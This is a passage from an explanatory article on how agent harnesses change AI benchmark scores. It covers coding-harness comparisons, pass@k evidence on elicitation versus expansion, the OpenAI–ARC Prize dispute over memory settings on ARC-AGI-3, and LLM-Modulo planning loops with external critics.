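Judging from the run logs, a harness can hold a model back. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, the agent got stuck on a final command that never finished. The model received no message it could act on. GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi, which may help explain why it did well there. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. On one task, Kimi had finished a design in OpenHands, but four faulty edits ended the run before it wrote any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

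The faulty edits were Kimi's mistake, so it would be fair to claim that Kimi uses editing tools unreliably, but false to claim that it could not solve the programming problem.

A company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it solved five fewer tasks than OpenHands. Codex was not the best harness for GPT on any of the three. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared companies' own harnesses with Inspect, a neutral one, on 570 tool-use cases with three attempts each. DeepSeek's harness raised its model's success rate by 4.4 points, while ZCode, the harness for GLM, lowered GLM's success rate by 6.8 points. For the Claude, GPT and Qwen models, the intervals for the difference in success rate include or reach zero.

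### Two experiments that found small effects

Liu and Han, at Shandong University, compared three coding harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, a command line, and doesn't shorten its history. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions, and automatic compaction of the history. Liu and Han tried seven models on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and four of those models on most of the remaining tasks.

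They used reruns as a baseline. On the hard tasks, changing the harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Changing the model changed the result on 26%. Agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

On the larger set, eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses had 90% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because it rules out differences of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

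There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The likely cause is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

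The cost varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the costs differed by only 8%. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a Berkeley study of seven models, in which the harness changed success rates by only a few points.

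Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3's three scores lie within 0.9 points of each other and Kimi K3's within 1.7. A weaker model, Inkling, scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues then divided up the variance in whether an attempt succeeded:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
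| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

The 0.3% sounds smaller than it is. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and such results vary a lot even when nothing changes. If two harnesses have success rates d apart, around an average of p, the harness explains this share of the variance:

(d/2)² / [p(1 − p)]

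The difference between success rates of 40% and 60% is large, but it explains only 4% of the variance in outcomes. In the experiment, the harnesses averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, so the harness's 0.3% share corresponds to a range of about three points. Comparing that share with the model's is more informative, since the choice of model explained about nine times as much variance. But at least two of the three models scored so close to 100% that no harness could have raised their scores much.

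### Why the results differ

Many of the large effects come from a specific obstacle in one harness, such as a command with no time limit or a response that the harness doesn't continue. A small context window can also be an obstacle. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment with a small window in which changing the harness raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. When the window is large enough, the same change may have no effect. Mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's window on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

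Such obstacles arise more easily in some types of task than in others. A model can repair a program by reading files, editing them and running the tests through a command line, which even the simplest of these harnesses provides. GAIA's questions often require finding something on the web, so the choice of browser or search tool matters more. Time limits are important in Terminal-Bench because it involves long-running commands.

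Extra tools can also do harm. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on the same code, and none of three richer harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent with any of four models. Of the twelve intervals for the difference in score, seven include zero and five are entirely negative. The drop was as large as 29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, which broke working code more often when it had more tools.

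Noise explains some of the smaller reported effects. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. When they first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have been reported as a harness effect if they had done only that run.

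Whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which harnesses and models the researchers compare. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. In a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, the pattern was nearly reversed, with scores varying by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 across twelve models. The harness will look more important if the harnesses differ widely and the models are similar, and less important if the reverse is true.

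The small effects in these experiments show that a simple harness is often enough for program repair, which fits the move towards simpler coding harnesses as models improve. They don't show that the bare model could do the work, because none of the experiments removes the harness altogether. Even mini-SWE-agent carries out the model's commands.

### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would need less help from the harness, but the results did not support it overall. The effect of the harness did differ between models, but at Level 2 the strongest Claude model gained the most from the planning harnesses. At Level 1, the gap between harnesses did shrink for stronger Claude models as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus.

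Hu and colleagues compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 300 program-repair tasks, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. With the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, the lead did not shrink steadily. It was slight for the weakest model, larger for those in the middle, and slight again for the strongest, with which OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

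Results differed on ProgramBench, a more open-ended benchmark that asks an agent to recreate a whole program after studying how the original behaves. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode, the more complex harness. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models could not make use of it.

The decline on program repair may be partly noise, since Hu and colleagues report no reruns. If two runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's hard set, the standard error is about 2 points for each gap on 300 tasks and about 3 points for a change between two gaps. The gap for the Qwen models narrowed by 3.3 points, which is about one standard error. Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' own reasoning, so neither they nor Starace tested models as people normally use them for such work.

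The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, strong models gained little from a different harness on easier or more familiar tasks and more on harder ones. This may be because the harder tasks left more room for improvement. In ReAct, Opus 4.7 already answered 83% of Level 1 questions, compared with 56% of Level 2 questions. Stronger models may also be better at using a harness. Starace could not separate these explanations.

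Tests of very small models don't settle whether the harness's effect changes with model size. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. The effect appeared to rise or fall with size depending on how they handled scores near zero or the maximum. Li and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 do rule out the simple version of the prediction, that strong models no longer depend on the harness. The effect is now often small on familiar tasks with a competent harness, but there is no good evidence that it disappears on hard tasks.

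### More reliable, or able to solve new problems?

A better harness can raise a score by helping the model succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally, or by letting it solve problems it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion, and try to distinguish them by running each task many times.

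They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a task has c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. Suppose that a harness raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 90%. Its pass@1 rises by 70 points, but its pass@64 barely moves, because 64 attempts at 20% almost always include a success. Expansion would raise pass@64 as well.

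Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 improve the harnesses. It read earlier versions of the code, along with their scores and logs, and proposed up to 40 new versions. The weights of the model under test stayed fixed. The researchers used separate validation tasks to choose a version, which they compared with the original harness. They also ran a stronger model, or the same model with more reasoning, in the original harness.

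Three tasks with a fixed input used GPT-OSS-20B as the model and GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger model. All figures are percentages except in the last column.

| Task | pass@1, old → new harness | pass@64, old → new harness | Stronger model, pass@1 and pass@64 | Problems gained and lost at 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 82.1 → 84.7 | 95.8 → 94.8 | 85.1 and 95.8 | 3 and 5 |
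| Criminal charges in a legal case | 18.9 → 44.0 | 53 → 56 | 28.0 and 60 | 7 and 4 |
| Ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6.3 → 9.6 | 28 → 32 | 16.9 and 35 | 7 and 3 |

On the legal task, the new harness more than doubled the small model's single-attempt score, putting it 16 points above the large model. But about 21 of the 25 points gained came from problems the small model had also solved at least once with the old harness. With 11 or more attempts, the large model was ahead again.

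The results differ when the agent can gather information. In one question from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the agent had to find who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. The system gained a new ability without any change to the model's weights. The model could already use the article, but the old harness never supplied it.

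These gains were limited on hard problems. With the old harness, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 70.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts. With the two chosen new harnesses, it solved 70.7% and 73.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 78.0% with the old harness. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would put the larger model only two or three questions ahead. When Kim and colleagues improved the harness again with more emphasis on hard questions, the single-attempt score rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share of questions solved at least once stayed the same.

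There were clearer signs of expansion on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web applications. The share of hard tasks solved at least once rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1% when the harness changed. Allowing more reasoning in the old harness also raised the share to 92.1%.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the improved text-classification harness was a general aid or a task-specific one, by moving it to three new kinds of text with labelled examples of each. After 64 attempts, the share of problems solved was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness. The code shows one reason: the improved harness used a template that allowed several answers. This suits legal cases with more than one charge, but on a banking task that required exactly one answer, the harness sometimes gave two.

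In these experiments, a better harness mostly made the model more reliable. It made new problems solvable mainly when it gave the model access to information or actions that the old harness had blocked. This may not hold for frontier models, since the models tested were much smaller. Whether a problem counts as newly solvable also depends on the number of attempts. A problem with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 2%, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the apparently new problems, though very rarely.

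### What a low score can prove

A low score in one harness can show that the system is unreliable at the task, which is what a buyer needs to know. But the score is only a lower bound on what the model's weights can contribute. Even 128 failures on the *Blow Out* question did not establish that the model was unable to answer it, because changing one search query led to a correct answer.

More attempts in the same harness help only if the failures come from chance. If the harness blocks the answer, every attempt will fail for the same reason. Varying the harness is more informative, especially when researchers find a likely obstacle in a log and can remove it. Strict grading can also be an obstacle. Kim and colleagues found that it rejected "The Siberian Husky is larger than the Cirneco dell'Etna" because the expected answer was just "Siberian Husky".

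A harness can cause one model to fail even if another model succeeds in it. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi, the harness in which Claude Opus 5 did worst on the same tasks.

A sceptic can make a stronger case that the limit lies in the model by showing that it fails in several competent harnesses, that the logs contain no timeouts or formatting errors, and that the failures occur at the same step of the reasoning. Results on the hard HotpotQA questions come close to providing this evidence for one small model. With each of the 40 harnesses from one search for a better design, it did worse than the larger model at every number of attempts. This doesn't prove that no harness could do better, but anyone who blames the harness would have to say what it should have done differently.

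## The dispute over memory settings in the ARC-AGI-3 games

In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed publicly about whether a model's low score on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from the model or from the harness that tested it. The foundation is a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, and ARC-AGI-3 is its collection of small puzzle games. When the benchmark launched in March, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

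### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet on another 55, which it calls semi-private, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. No text explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experiment. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

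Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and the score therefore depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful first-time player needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose people need 10 actions to finish a level. An AI that also needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human number, so an AI that would have finished in 60 gets nothing. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, so an AI that matches the human number on the first two levels and finishes no others gets 20%.

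Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. A system would get roughly that score by completing the first level of four of the 55 semi-private games at human speed and nothing else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

ARC Prize contrasts these scores with a figure of 100% for people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The 100% therefore means that people can solve every game, not that the average person solves them all. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

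### Why ARC Prize ruled out harnesses

ARC Prize announced in March that it would test models without a harness for its official scores. It wanted to measure how well a model handles problems nobody has prepared it for, and a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To illustrate this, it published a program that replays human players' moves on the public games and gets a near-perfect score without working anything out. The human testers also had no briefing and no tools.

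An experiment supported the decision. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves, because a history of full grids soon fills the context window. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

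ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids and send moves in the required format, since otherwise no harness could have raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1%. That follows, at least for TR87. ARC Prize also concluded that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games, but the example only partly supports this. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to one unseen game and failed to carry over to another.

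The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own results, gives a score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if the harness scored 100% on the three games it was built around, it would have averaged about 43% on the other 22, so it had considerable success on other games but was far from general.

### What the official setup kept between moves

The test with "no harness" still used a very simple one, software that sent each new grid to the model and carried out its reply. The standing prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and asked for the exact action to take. The prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

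That sentence determined what the model could remember. Anything in the visible reply stayed in the history, but the private reasoning trace before it did not. If a model worked out the rules in private and replied with only a move, its history would include the move but not the rules. Around the beginning of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to write down information to keep. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

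Before then, ARC Prize had attributed the near-zero scores to weaknesses in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a button did but not how to use it to win. They mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. They also sometimes finished a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck on the second because it still misunderstood what clicking did.

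Some of these failures are what one would expect if a model forgot its own thoughts. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognised that movements were mirrored but kept going back to the idea that it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. (ARC Prize studied GPT-5.5 in a special mode that made it describe its thinking, so those replays were not the ones behind its official score.) Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's mistake less well, because it kept the same wrong idea from one level to the next.

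### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* linked the low score to a type of intelligence that AI struggles with. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled, because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They read its game logs and published their explanation on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

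They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. A model on the second or third level might no longer see how it had solved the first.

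The researchers then ran the model through a newer OpenAI interface with two settings turned on. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other used compaction instead of cutting off the beginning of a long history. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, use both. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first level.

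OpenAI changed both settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. But the weights and the games stayed the same, and neither setting contains information about the games. The extra 25 points are therefore an elicitation gap, and they can't be explained by the hints from designers that ARC Prize worries about.

The 38.3% should not be compared with the official 7.8%, because the two scores come from different games and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. The March paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, whereas a November version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The headline comparison in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% a few days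 earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but that was an official score without OpenAI's settings.

ARC Prize responded that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If it had, the shared setup was less neutral than it seemed. Either way, the official test did not limit every model equally, since Opus 5 scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

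### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in both setups, at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, calls the minimal setup the Standard harness, although the March paper had presented such a setup as having no harness. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

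| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
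| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the cases both harnesses solved.

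In the standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This is possibly because a model with no private trace has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves. At low effort, some of that thinking would be private and lost. Chance may also have played a part, since ARC Prize reports single runs, though 18 points is a large difference for chance alone.

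In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus small bonuses for success.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its own company designed for it.

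Outside ARC Prize, the distinction often disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. News reports, including one that TNW later corrected, set this beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The following comparisons are easier to interpret:

| Comparison | Games | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% → 38.3% | Public | The memory settings |
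| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% → GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | Semi-private | The model |
| GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% → 98.6% | Semi-private | The memory settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% → GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Semi-private | Both |

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The new model accounts for a 55-point gain without the adapter. The memory settings alone were not enough for a nearly perfect score, since GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same settings as the adapter, had got little more than a third of the available score on the public games.

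The gap remained in the 4 December results reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The choice of harness therefore affects which model is ahead. ARC Prize's *Results*, a November table with one score per model and no column for the harness, lists GPT-6.2 first at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Fable's score presumably comes from an adapter, since it is so far above 81.2%. The table also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, so anyone who uses it to judge how fast models are improving will credit the models with some gains that came from the change in harness.

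### Harnesses built for the games

Other teams changed much more than the memory settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Their paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reports scores on the public games of about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

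On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings and 95.4% in Schema. The Schema score is somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Claude's 99% is not a score for Opus 4.8 alone, because the second attempts used a different model.

Nvidia's harness, NOOA, has the model write reusable Python helpers and save what it learns in files. It scored 85.1% on the public games and cost $332. ARC Prize adapted an existing harness, OpenClaw, to give the model memory and code execution. In ARC Prize's trial, it scored 5.2% on the same games and cost $2,912. The community leaderboard doesn't list the models used, so some of this difference may come from the models. The difference still suggests that memory and code execution are not enough if the model or the harness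 uses them poorly.

Harnesses like these could contain a great deal of human insight into the games. The competition provides some evidence because it uses the fully private set. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. Midway through the contest, the same team had won a prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, in a harness that ARC Prize (2026) compares to Duke's. So a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on games its builders have never seen, which weakens the claim that such systems only work on familiar games. But the builders still knew what kind of game to expect, so their success is little evidence of how such systems would do on other kinds of tasks.

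Astra needed less of this help because it could write the tools itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a sandbox for running code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another to predict patrol movements, and wrote a script to check its predictions against the grid. In other games it wrote small libraries of code.

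Astra's notes in the ordinary tests were also unusually compact. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote its plan for the mechanisms of two colours as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had made up during play. Such notes probably partly explain why Astra did as well as it did in the standard harness, where it had to choose what to carry forward.

### Which score describes the model

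ARC Prize defends the standard score first by pointing out that the harness gives the model everything a player needs. The model sees each grid and can write down as much as it likes. Working out what to remember is part of learning an unfamiliar game, so a system that leaves this to special software is getting help with the task. A shared interface also keeps comparisons between models from becoming comparisons of their makers' memory features. With the adapter, ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the provider preserves. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

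OpenAI argues that the standard score measures its model in a setup nobody uses. It trains and deploys its models to reason in private with their earlier reasoning still available, so removing that reasoning after every move puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. Unlike a harness with built-in strategies, keeping the reasoning gives the model no information about the games. On this view, a developer who wants to know how the model will behave in a product should look at a test that uses the product's settings.

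The comparison with people favours OpenAI on one point. ARC Prize's human testers remembered what they had been thinking when they pressed the last button, so they didn't have to reconstruct their theory of the game before pressing the next. But they had no scratch pad. A model in the standard harness has a scratch pad but no memory of its private thoughts, and in the adapter it has both, so neither setup quite reproduces the human conditions.

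Both scores belong to the weights together with a harness, so neither has a better claim to be the score of "the model". Which one to use depends on the claim being tested. The adapter score is evidence against the claim that Astra cannot work out the rules and goal of a new game from experience, because retained reasoning and summaries of earlier play can preserve a discovery only after the model has made it. The claim that Astra is unreliable at deciding what to write down for later is better supported. The standard score is evidence for it but doesn't prove it, because the standard harness also cuts off old history and may disturb the model in other ways.

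ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to eventually become part of the models. If that happens, the line between what the two scores measure will move again.

### What became of the near-zero scores

The March paper reported that people could solve every game, while models scored below 1%. It attributed the gap to differences in reasoning and to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. The scores correctly described how those models performed in that setup, but within six months it became clear that they were poor evidence of a lasting limit on language models. Even without the adapter scores, Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness shows that systems of this kind can learn such games.

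It is harder to say how much the March models could have done with a better memory. Opus 4.6's result on TR87 shows that at least one of its zeros did not reflect a fixed limit of its weights, but the Duke harness gave it code as well as access to its history. It still scored zero on BP35 with that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points from OpenAI's settings, but it was a later and probably stronger model, so the March models would not necessarily have gained as much. To isolate the effect of memory, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same games with their reasoning retained and nothing else changed.

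Astra's results also led ARC Prize to revise its view of efficiency. It now observes that once a leading model has understood how a game works, the model generally needs about as many actions as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that AI systems might come to solve the games but would need many more actions than people. The foundation still does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do.

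## Planning puzzles with and without outside help

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules, but researchers in automated planning, an older branch of AI, mostly study problems whose rules, starting position and goal are fully specified. The solver only has to find a sequence of actions from the start to the goal. The best-known claim that language models cannot plan comes from tests on such problems by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University.

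### Blocksworld and its disguised version

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turns the kinds of problem used in the International Planning Competition into prompts for language models. Most of the scores people quote come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt lists four actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) and their conditions. For example, the hand can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top of it.

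In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red. Four actions are enough: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red. GPT-4 used six because it also moved the red block off the blue one unnecessarily. Its answer was still marked correct, since any plan that works passes this test. A program translates each answer into formal notation and checks it, so no one has to judge the plan by eye.

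The automatic check matters to the group's argument. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the position paper with the "by themselves" claim, distinguishes knowing about planning from assembling a plan that can be carried out. A model can write a wedding plan that reads well but has two steps that conflict, and nobody will notice unless somebody tries to follow it.

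Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading words in place of the names of the actions and relations. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which ignores what the names mean, but language models did much worse. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists results for ten models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. People would probably find the disguised version harder too, but a person with a key to the new words could translate them back. When the researchers gave GPT-4 such a key, it solved only 10% of the disguised problems.

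Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving roughly suitable plans from their training data rather than working plans out. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. That argument concerns a single forward pass, but in the tests the models wrote out whole plans, and prompting them to reason step by step helped little. So in early 2024 the claim was well supported for both the network and the short reasoning that models wrote at the time.

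### One round of LLM-Modulo

The group's proposal, LLM-Modulo, keeps the model as a source of candidate plans and leaves acceptance to external checkers, which they call critics. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested it on scheduling tasks. Suppose that a traveller wants to spend four days in Rome, three in Vienna and two in Oslo, and that no direct flight connects Rome and Oslo. One round goes like this:

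1. The harness sends the model the request, some worked examples and the required answer format.
2. The model proposes Vienna, then Rome, then Oslo.
3. A format critic confirms that software can read the answer.
4. Other critics check the lengths of the stays, the flights, and whether the traveller is in the right city for any fixed event. The flight critic rejects the trip from Rome to Oslo.
5. A controller collects the complaints and writes a new prompt, which contains the original request, the rejected plan and the reason for the rejection.

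The model might then propose Rome, Vienna, Oslo, which passes. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan or after ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
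| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The jump from 3.4% to 40% may be weak evidence about planning. GPT-4o alone scored lower on these trips than the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 6.2%, so something incidental, such as the answer format, may have caused failures that the first round of feedback fixed.

The critics were also unusually good, because Gundawar and colleagues took them from the benchmark's own grading code. The system could make up to ten attempts, checked against the same standard used to score it. Few real tasks come with such a checker, although the researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo could write equally effective critics that needed only small repairs. In this design, experts help build the critics once for each domain and users help complete their problem descriptions, but nobody coaches the model between rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude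 this coaching because a person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be doing the planning.

The loop guarantees that any plan it returns has satisfied the critics, but not that it will return one, since that depends on what the model proposes. On classical planning problems, with feedback from a checking program, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in a delivery puzzle called Logistics. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model hardly ever proposed an acceptable plan. In the successful cases, the whole system did the planning, because the model wrote every plan but needed the checker to find out which ones were wrong and why.

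### How reasoning models changed the claim

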